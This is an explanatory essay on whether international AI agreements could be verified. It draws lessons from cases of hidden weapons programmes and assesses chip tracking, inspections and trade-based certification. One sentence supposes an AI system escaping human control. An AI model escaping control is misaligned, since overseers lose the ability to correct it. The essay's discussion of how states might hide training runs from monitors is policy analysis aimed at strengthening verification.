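Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a germ grown for a vaccine may look exactly like one grown for a weapon. Telling them apart is also difficult when the same process produces both versions, or when a state can quickly convert one into the other. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses are harder to distinguish.

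Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. Nuclear technology is expensive, has few uses and usually sits on isolated sites, so an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about the country's tanks or submarines. Drones are cheap and have many uses, so an inspector at a drone factory could learn about weapons the treaty doesn't cover and could pass trade secrets to a competitor.

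| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to a treaty (long-range missiles since 1970) | Inspections are risky but hardly necessary (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Inspections are necessary, and states can tolerate them (nuclear technology) | The "dead zone": inspections are necessary, but states won't tolerate them (cyber weapons, satellites since 1970) |

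Satellites show how the dead zone prevents agreement. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted to include the Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban, and that the inspections it would require could reveal too much about other American satellites. Yet the same two governments signed missile treaties in 1979 and 1987, so hostility alone does not explain why the anti-satellite talks failed.

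A technology can also become easier to control. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when Soviet military and civilian rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos and the civilian rockets had grown larger. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides reached a deal.

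Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed category over time. By their own grading, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Some of the grades look generous. For example, they count the lack of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, although governments had little reason to want one. The theory also concerns whether states can reach an agreement and what kind, not whether they keep it.

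### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone. The signs of military use lie inside the software, so inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings. States would refuse because the same software might run other weapons and valuable commercial products. This is a forecast, since AI was not one of the 24 technologies they studied. They left out components and supporting technologies, such as microprocessors.

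The forecast looks right for AI models, because an army could switch one from planning deliveries to planning air strikes in minutes. But a treaty could cap training compute for everyone instead of restricting military use. Inspectors would then need to know only how much computing went into a model, not what it was for. This would be easier to check but still difficult, because the chips that train models can also run them for users. Inspectors might also still see a developer's most valuable designs, or learn about the other customers in the data centre. A cap would therefore reduce the detection problem more than the disclosure problem.

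A cap on AI training would require states to give up more than the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does. The NPT lets states without nuclear weapons enrich uranium for power stations if they accept inspections, but a cap on training would stop civilian projects too.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could restrict how others use a technology instead of who possesses it, as the proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would. Under such a rule, however, other states can respond only after the damage is done. Vaynman and Volpe think this risk may be tolerable, but it would not be for an AI system that had escaped human control.

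### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promised not to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped write it and was one of the three governments that kept its official documents. The convention had no inspectors, but a member that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

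The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme behind Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies on security agreements and their lessons for AI, reports that the organisation operated from 1973 to 1991 and employed over 50,000 people. Biopreparat produced large amounts of anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some germs for delivery by intercontinental missile.

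An accident nearly exposed the wider Soviet programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly said it suspected a breach, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Nobody had the right to inspect the site, and the work continued for another decade.

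In 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, the director of a Biopreparat institute, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a more senior official, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed how large it was.

Britain and the United States first raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Russia faced no formal penalty. The three countries agreed to visit one another's laboratories, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s, before foreigners had seen the main Russian military sites. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure that all the work ended.

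The reforms were weak. Since 1987, members have been supposed to report every year on their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease, but many do not. Negotiators then spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States objected that a cheat could still hide its work at sites it did not have to declare, and that inspectors might see companies' confidential information. The proposed inspections were thus too weak to catch a determined cheat and too intrusive for industry, much as Vaynman and Volpe's theory would predict.

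### Iraq's nuclear programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepting inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Vaynman and Volpe think states accept these inspections because nuclear sites reveal little about anything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors working for Moscow would steal nuclear know-how, but they did not mention risks to other military secrets.

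Iraq used a real research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, as cover for its secret nuclear weapons programme. The centre had reactors from the Soviet Union and France. IAEA inspectors came about twice a year to check the nuclear material Iraq had declared, and they correctly found it in order. The secret work used other material and other buildings, some of them on the same site, but in practice the inspectors visited only the places Iraq had declared.

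Israel bombed one of Iraq's reactors in 1981. Iraq then put far more effort into enriching uranium and hid this work for about ten years. Many later estimates put Iraq within a few years of a bomb.

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council's ceasefire terms gave them the right to go anywhere in the country, and a defector told them what to look for. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away. That September, inspectors found documents on weapons design, and Iraq held them in a Baghdad car park for four days because they refused to return the documents.

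The IAEA dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme over the following years, but lasting distrust from Iraq's earlier deception made even accurate reports about the country easier to dismiss. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and they found no revived programme either.

Iraq's case also led to the most important reform of nuclear inspections. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement.

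| | Ordinary inspections | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state reports | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, related research, and the manufacture and export of key equipment |
| Where inspectors routinely go | Agreed points inside declared plants | Any building on a nuclear site, and some places elsewhere |
| Notice for a visit | 24 hours to a week | Usually 24 hours, or two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting |
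| What they look for | Declared material that has gone missing | Also traces of undeclared work, for example in dust samples |

During inspections under the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol, a state may shield sensitive details as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. The same compromise could be useful for inspecting data centres. But the protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought one into force, and a government planning a secret nuclear weapons programme, as Iraq did in the 1980s, would have good reason not to.

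### Libya and the Khan network

Libya joined the NPT in 1975. Its small research centre at Tajoura, which had a Soviet reactor that the IAEA inspected, gave its weapons programme some cover. But Libya hid the programme mainly by buying it from abroad, in pieces, through ordinary-looking trade.

The main seller was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he took designs for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, from the Netherlands to Pakistan. He later sold the technology through a network that included a factory in Malaysia, trading companies in Dubai and engineers from Europe. Iran and North Korea were also customers. Some suppliers knew what they were making, while others may have thought they were filling normal industrial orders.

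Libya began to receive centrifuges from Khan in about 1997, and it later obtained drawings for a nuclear warhead. It kept these purchases secret for about six years, but it never enriched a significant amount of uranium, because getting thousands of centrifuges to work was much harder than buying them.

American and British spies, not inspectors, uncovered the trade. They had informants inside the network. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials unloaded five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was already in secret talks with the two governments about ending his isolation. He gave up the programme in December 2003.

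In 2004, Khan confessed on Pakistani television and received a pardon the next day. That year, the United States flew the most sensitive equipment out of Libya and rewarded Gaddafi by lifting most of its sanctions. But in 2011, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him, and North Korea's government has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

Libya signed an Additional Protocol in 2004, but the protocol could not stop private traffickers in other countries. The Security Council therefore passed Resolution 1540 the same year. It requires every state to ban private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. The Council can bind all UN members without asking each one to ratify a treaty. A similar resolution on AI would bind states that had refused to join a treaty, but any of the five permanent members, including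 the United States and China, could veto it.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013. A month earlier, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, had killed about 1,400 people, and the United States had threatened air strikes. Syria promised to declare all its chemical weapons and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

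Syria declared 41 chemical weapons facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025). The declared chemicals left the country in 2014 for destruction, and inspectors confirmed that Syria had destroyed its declared production plants. The inspectors had certified only what the government had told them about, but some people concluded that Syria had no chemical weapons left. An incomplete declaration therefore helped hide whatever Syria had left out. The chemical industry also made weapons easier to hide, because a country can lawfully hold chlorine for treating water, and chlorine can also kill people.

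Inspectors suspected deception early. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 problems that its staff have raised with the declaration since 2014. Syria has resolved seven of them. By October 2024, the government had amended the declaration 20 times, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). The attacks also continued. In *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, Flatoff (2026) describes a sarin attack in 2017 and a chlorine attack in 2018. The United States responded to each with air strikes.

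The formal response was slower. In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office, the Oman Observer reported. It was the first time the OPCW had punished a member this way, according to Newsday. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria from stronger measures. The case was still largely unresolved when Wasil and colleagues wrote about it in 2024.

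Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. In May 2026, more than 12 years after Syria joined the convention, the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to a United Nations account of a Security Council meeting. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* quotes the OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, as saying that the find confirmed what his staff had reported since 2014.

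Syria has since arrested 18 people suspected of involvement in the programme, Deutsch (2026) reported for Reuters. In July 2026 the OPCW's council restored the country's rights by consensus, on a proposal that DW says 67 states sponsored. The council was rewarding cooperation more than full compliance, because as late as May Syria had completed none of the steps that members had set in 2021 as the condition for restoring those rights.

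Inspectors confirmed in August that Syria had destroyed 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In late November the Syrian state news agency announced that a first chemical missile had been destroyed, also under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

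The full extent of Syria's chemical weapons programme may never be known. The OPCW has information about more than 100 further locations that may have played a part in it, but by May 2026 its teams had visited only just over 20 sites. Israeli air strikes have damaged some of the evidence, and war in the region forced inspectors to leave for several weeks in the spring. Even a willing government can lose track of what it inherited. At one location near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria had told the OPCW about them. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a 100% accurate declaration.

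Syria's deception led the OPCW to set up one team to check the country's declaration of its chemical weapons and, after a vote in 2018, another to identify those responsible for attacks. Before that vote, the OPCW's investigators could say that a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it.

### How the breaches came out

A defector exposed the Soviet programme, a lost war exposed Iraq's, informants exposed Libya's, and the fall of the government exposed Syria's hidden weapons. Routine inspections did not provide the decisive evidence in any of these cases. Inspections still helped in Syria, where inspectors identified the right problems years before they could prove anything and knew what to ask when the government changed.

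These breaches stayed at least partly hidden for about six to 14 years. That is a serious concern for AI, because in Gan's example of a joint pause, a secret AI programme needed only 12 months to catch up. There might also be fewer people who could reveal a breach. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, any of whom could have talked, while a secret training run might need a few hundred.

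The known cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude breaches that nobody discovered. Suppose ten states start secret programmes in the same year, and each programme has a 10% chance of exposure each year it remains secret. The average programme would stay hidden for ten years. But after the first decade, a historian would know of only six or seven programmes, which had been exposed after 4.6 years on average. Judging from those cases alone, the historian would underestimate how long programmes stay secret by more than half.

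A government that considered cheating but decided against it because of the inspection rules would not appear in the record either, which biases the record in the other direction. Known cases therefore cannot show what share of attempts inspections catch or prevent.

### What carries over to AI

Wasil and colleagues draw lessons for AI from five security arrangements on nuclear energy, American and Russian nuclear arsenals, chemical weapons, biological weapons and exports of sensitive goods. They put verification first, and contrast the inspections in the nuclear and chemical treaties with their absence from the Biological Weapons Convention. The contrast is fair, but Iraq cheated for a decade with inspectors in the country. Much depends on whether inspectors can visit sites that a state has not declared.

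States may also leave a right to inspect unused. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of another member, which cannot refuse and may get only 12 hours' notice. Wasil and colleagues count this power among the reasons for the treaty's effectiveness, yet no member used it in the convention's first 25 years, even against Syria. An accuser that finds nothing looks foolish and may face a challenge in return. An AI treaty might do better to let its inspectors choose some sites themselves, so that no government has to make an accusation.

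They also recommend sharing the benefits of the technology, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy, to give states a reason to join. This could work for AI, but the foreign reactors and training that Iraq and Libya received for peaceful purposes also gave both states experts and a respectable reason to employ them. Access to a finished AI service would probably carry less risk than access to the model itself or to large numbers of chips.

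Wasil and colleagues warn that agreements must keep up with technology. After Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program was exposed, the IAEA took six years to approve the Additional Protocol, and each state then had to decide whether to accept it. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Any one of them can block an update, and Russia has done so. An AI treaty would need a faster procedure, such as letting a technical body adjust the limits unless a majority of members objects.

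Enforcement of these treaties can also fail. The IAEA and the OPCW can report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, but a permanent member can veto enforcement action. A state can also openly stop inspections. Russia halted American inspections of its nuclear forces in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the New START treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

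### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference between AI models and nuclear weapons is that models can be easily copied. Inspectors can watch a bomb being taken apart and weigh uranium to see whether any is missing. They could not confirm that a state had deleted every copy of an AI model, because a copy fits on a few storage drives. Khan's customers needed thousands of precisely made parts, but someone who steals a model needs only enough chips to run it. Disarmament after a breach would therefore be much less reliable for AI, so a treaty would depend more on preventing the forbidden training run.

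Private companies also lead in AI, whereas governments ran all four weapons programmes. Inspectors would need access to competing businesses. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to Vaynman and Volpe, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, and the convention includes such protections. But a leading AI company may want to build a system that a treaty would forbid, while chemical companies were not trying to make nerve gas.

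States have not agreed on what would count as a violation of an AI treaty. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. No similar figure exists for AI. A limit in FLOP is easy to write, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a limit that covers every dangerous model one year may miss some the next. A ban on dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, but states would have to agree on which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them.

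Under the Biological Weapons Convention, legality depends largely on purpose rather than on fixed limits, so the same germs can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons laboratory. This kept the treaty broad enough to cover new science, but it also let the Soviet Union offer an innocent explanation for almost everything outsiders could see.

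## Would a breach of an AI treaty be noticed in time?

Governments hid the earlier weapons programmes for about six to 14 years. A forbidden AI training run might take only months, so states would have to find it much faster. Their deadline is the breakout time, the time between a state's decision to break an agreement and its reaching the forbidden capability. Other states can stop the breach only if

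time to notice + time to confirm + time to agree on a response + time to act < breakout time.

Suppose a state secretly starts a banned run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 hidden chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The run takes 116 days. If other states notice after 60 days, confirm it in 10 and agree on a response in 30, they have 16 days left to act. With 30,000 chips, the run would take 39 days and finish before anyone noticed. (Building the site takes longer and might give earlier warning, unless the state hid its chips before the treaty began.)

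The evidence must also persuade governments that did not collect it, since a penalty may depend on their support. A satellite image of a windowless building with heavy cooling may convince the country that took it, but an ally with trade at stake can claim it is a warehouse. Governments may also distrust intelligence from a single country, since the intelligence on Iraqi weapons that the United States showed the UN Security Council in 2003 turned out to be wrong. Findings from a multinational team of inspectors who had counted the chips themselves would be harder to dismiss.

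### What each kind of evidence can show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared data centres do only what their owners report and checking that nobody has a large undeclared one. A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is less likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 90% of forbidden runs in declared data centres but only 30% at hidden sites, the detection rate that matters is 30%, just below the 32% needed to deter cheating in Gan's example.

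The table combines their assessment with those in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that no state has signed.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Who bought large numbers of chips | Smuggled chips, and how buyers use the rest | Usable now |
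| Power use and satellite images | Sites with about 10,000 chips or more | Smaller, buried or disguised sites | Usable now |
| Visits by inspectors | How many chips a site holds | Sites nobody suspects, and most past computations | Usable now |
| Sensors and data taps attached to chips | Whether chips do what their owner reports | Undeclared sites, and small runs within the margin of error | Needs more research |
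| Security features inside chips | A detailed log of each chip's work | Work on chips that the owner has hacked | Needs more research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, false records and plans | A project with few, loyal staff | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Potentially any of these | Well-guarded projects | In use, but hard for other governments to check |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over hunting for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a state could spread one training run over many small sites. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), investigators can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. They could probably trace much of the rest too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore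 contain roughly a million chips at most, though most of those chips are surely not in one place. A cluster of that size could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in little more than a day. A site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, according to the paper, but it cannot be ruled out.

Large data centres are easier to find because they use so much electricity. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 MW before cooling, and the transmission lines are visible in satellite images. A thousand chips need only 0.7 MW, which could easily be mistaken for a factory's electricity use. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters, which also use a lot of power, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods, because a state can build underground or even underwater. However,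 such a project would need specialist contractors, who might reveal it.

Inspectors could check a declared data centre with a method called compute accounting. The owner lists every job, the inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust, and the listed jobs must add up to the hours the chips ran. Even a small gap could hide a large run. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the records account for 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 could hide a run of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above the limit of 10²⁴ in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

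People who work on a model may report a breach that instruments miss. Developers named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a breach, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. With a team of 20, the chance would be 18%. The true odds are probably lower because a government would choose its staff for loyalty, and they will fall further as AI does more of the engineering.

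### What inspectors could do today

Inspectors could begin by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. They could also limit the connections between chips, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a slow link to the outside. Such a group could send text to users but could not usefully join a large training run. Setting up these groups would need only minor changes to existing equipment. As a last resort, a state could switch its chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but it would lose the chips' economic benefits.

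Engineers still have to develop the less intrusive tools. The best data taps would require redesigning the hardware that connects chips, and full sensor coverage could require millions of devices. Security features inside chips could reveal the most, but lone researchers with small budgets have broken similar protections from leading companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitor in under two years, and then fit it to existing chips. More than a year later, Barnett (2026) wrote in *The Closing Window* that chip monitoring still had to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

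A treaty signed soon would therefore depend heavily on foreign inspectors inside data centres. States would probably resist letting them in, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give.

### Inspections on demand

The draft by Scher and colleagues would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. A party would have 120 days to register these clusters and would update the list at least every 90 days. If another party had credible evidence of a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can.

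| | Draft AI treaty (proposed) | Chemical Weapons Convention (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Any party | Any party |
| Who decides | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, must agree by consensus | The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it |
| Access to the site | Within 24 hours of the council's decision | Within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country |
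| Time to answer a formal question | 5 days | 10 days |

Inspections under the AI draft would be faster but much easier to block. China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory, whereas an accused state has no vote on the inspection under the chemical treaty. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, although the draft provides for lists of approved people to limit delays. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely partly on their own intelligence services, and the draft gives both countries all the data the treaty's technical body collects. But a third country that suspected either power could not force an inspection.

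A state probably couldn't empty a large data centre in 24 hours, especially since the draft lets officials watch the site and search departing vehicles during that time, but it could delete records. Inspectors who arrived a day later might be able to prove that the state had hidden 10,000 chips, but not what it had trained on them. That could be enough, because hiding the chips would itself be a breach.

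The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections in any country each year, unless the council changes the number. If a country had 200 suspicious sites and only one hid a data centre, 20 random visits would have a 10% chance of including it. Inspectors would need good tips, which is one reason the draft offers whistleblowers asylum and cancels secrecy agreements that would silence them.

States can also leave a right to inspect unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state requested a challenge inspection for at least 25 years. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that states tend not to request these inspections when the suspected state has a powerful protector. Syria, which had Russia's support, fits this pattern. The analysis, done at Uppsala University, covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from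 1959 to 2015.

They found that 95% of treaties between two states let the parties inspect each other. For 13 years, for example, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. An international organisation supplied the inspectors in 47% of treaties with more members, compared with 5% of two-party treaties. These organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often. The figures show what negotiators chose, which may differ from what worked. The draft by Scher and colleagues combines both models. The United States and China would check each other, and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of all parties.

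Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual power use or chip movements should automatically trigger an inspection. This would help with a protected suspect, but false alarms could overwhelm the inspectors. The United States has roughly 5,000 data centres. If the system wrongly flagged 1% of them each month, the 50 false alarms a month would use up the draft's yearly allowance of 20 inspections in under two weeks. Recruiting enough experts would also be hard, because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

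The draft also bars parties from interfering with one another's spy satellites or hiding forbidden work from those satellites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found such clauses only in two-party treaties and think it would be new to include one in a wider AI treaty. But Scher and colleagues cite similar wording in the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which is open to all states but has never entered into force.

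### Why breaches may become harder to detect

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. (He also helped write the draft treaty, so the two works are not independent.) One reason is that chips are spreading. Most computing power is still in a few large data centres, but a cheat needs only enough untracked chips for one run. If the world has 20 million chips and 5% are untracked, that is one million chips. If the total grows to 100 million, two million are untracked even if the share falls to 2%. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips in advance, or refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres.

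The other reason is that training keeps getting more efficient. Suppose a dangerous model takes 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and the compute needed falls threefold a year. A state that wants to finish in about 100 days would then need:

| | Compute for the same model | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 30,000 |
| After one year | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 |
| After two years | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3,300 |
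| After three years | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1,100 |

After three years, the run needs one twenty-seventh as much compute. Scher and colleagues think governments could find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. In this example, finding the hidden site goes from easy to doubtful in three years, even if the inspectors make no mistakes.

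The estimates that Barnett cites range from threefold to 60-fold a year. At the 60-fold rate, the run would need about 500 chips after one year. After three years it would need 1/216,000 of the original compute, and a single chip could finish it in about two weeks. Three years at that pace would be extraordinary, and a treaty should not be judged on that case alone. But the range is so wide that nobody can say how long monitoring would keep working.

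Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. To offset three years of threefold annual gains, the draft's limit on unmonitored clusters would have to drop from 16 chips to less than one, and inspectors would have to monitor personal computers.

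For this reason the draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI cheaper to train. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban, including methods for finding covert projects and for monitoring organisations that do similar work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But a new idea may need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and interviews would reveal much less if AI systems did the research. Baker and colleagues doubt that any treaty could prevent a given capability forever, and see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

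### Why running a model is harder to police

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Those chips would need about two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the best open-weight models, which Barnett estimates at about 1,000 gigabytes. A cluster of this size could therefore run a forbidden model immediately, even though it is too small to train one in a reasonable time.

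Inspectors could recognize a large training run by its size alone, but to tell how a model was being used, they would also have to look more closely at what the chips were doing. A model that designs a medicine and one that designs a poison may use the same chips in much the same way, so inspectors would have to read the requests sent to the model or confirm that only approved models were running. Either check could expose private or military information.

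Deleting the model would not guarantee that every copy was gone, because developers routinely save many copies during training and someone may have taken one before the inspectors arrived. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids much of this problem by letting people keep using existing models, on the assumption that those models are not dangerous enough to need control. That assumption dates from 2025, and it becomes less safe each time developers train a more capable model before a treaty takes effect.

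## Can trade rules and aid bring reluctant states in?

Even perfect monitoring would do nothing about a state that never joined a treaty. Other governments can put pressure on it by refusing its products until it meets agreed standards (conditional market access). They can also offer it money or technology for joining. In the earlier condition for staying out, G > L + q × S + h × H, trade restrictions raise the expected penalty for outsiders (q × S), and aid raises the value of membership (L).

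### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a system built on trade bars, which no government has adopted. It leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. The plan works in five steps:

1. States set up an International AI Organization (IAIO), which agrees minimum standards. One possible standard would make each country license models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
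2. The IAIO audits countries, not companies. It certifies a country that has passed the necessary laws and can enforce them.
3. Certified countries bar AI products if any part of the supply chain involves an uncertified country.
4. They also refuse to export AI inputs, such as chips, to uncertified countries.
5. After a transition period, a country can keep its certificate only if it imposes both bars itself.

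Each country's own regulator would oversee its AI companies, so foreign inspectors would not need to see the companies' secrets. This avoids much of the disclosure problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. But a regulator may be lenient with a company its government favors, and the IAIO would have to detect that from outside. A country without its own experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies.

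### Why members would punish, and how the system could unravel

Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker. Suppose a country loses its certificate, and barring its products would cost each member 3 in lost trade. A member that kept trading with it would save 3 and, without the fifth step, lose nothing. Under the fifth step, that member would also lose its own certificate, which would cost it perhaps 24 in trade with all the other members, so it would do better to bar the products. Governments that wanted to be lenient would have to agree to change the rules together, so the difficulty of coordinating helps enforcement.

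The same incentives can lead other members to leave if a key market quits. Suppose countries A, B, C and D are all members, and A quits. D sells $6 billion of AI products a year to A and $5 billion to B and C combined, so it leaves too. C sells $5 billion to A, $6 billion to B and $2 billion to D. If only A had left, C would have stayed, because it would have had $8 billion of sales to members and $5 billion to nonmembers. After D leaves, C has $6 billion of sales to members and $7 billion to nonmembers, so it also leaves.

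Trager and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They expect that if a few key markets left, the agreement might not survive, or might survive only in a weaker version with optional enforcement. Starting the system is hard for the same reason, because a certificate is worth little until several large markets require it.

The fifth step also shifts the hard political decision to the IAIO, where someone must still withdraw the certificate of a member that keeps trading with an outsider. If that member is a large economy, the other members will have a strong reason to pressure the auditors.

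### Landing rights and port inspections

The plan borrows from aviation, shipping and finance. In aviation, the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and audits governments, but it cannot ground a plane. The United States adds the penalty through its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which checks whether foreign governments supervise their airlines properly. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* page, the check assesses the country's ability, not that of individual airlines.

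Mexico failed this assessment in May 2021. Its airlines could continue their existing flights to the United States but could not add routes, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names, according to *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). The FAA also sent experts to help. Mexico regained its rating in September 2023, and its transport ministry expected about 50 new routes in the short term, according to ch-aviation's *Mexico regains FAA Category 1, touts new US routes*. The penalty was mild and well targeted because it limited Mexican airlines' growth in the US market without stranding passengers.

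In its first assessments, the FAA found that two-thirds of aviation authorities had deficiencies. By 2022, 90% of rated countries met the standards, according to a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022). The FAA treats this as broad evidence that the programme works, but it also removes countries from the list when they have no flights to the United States and little contact with the agency. If 30 of 100 countries failed and 20 of those then dropped off the list, the pass rate would rise from 70% to 88% without any country improving. Trager and colleagues also point out that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, though better aircraft surely explain much of that.

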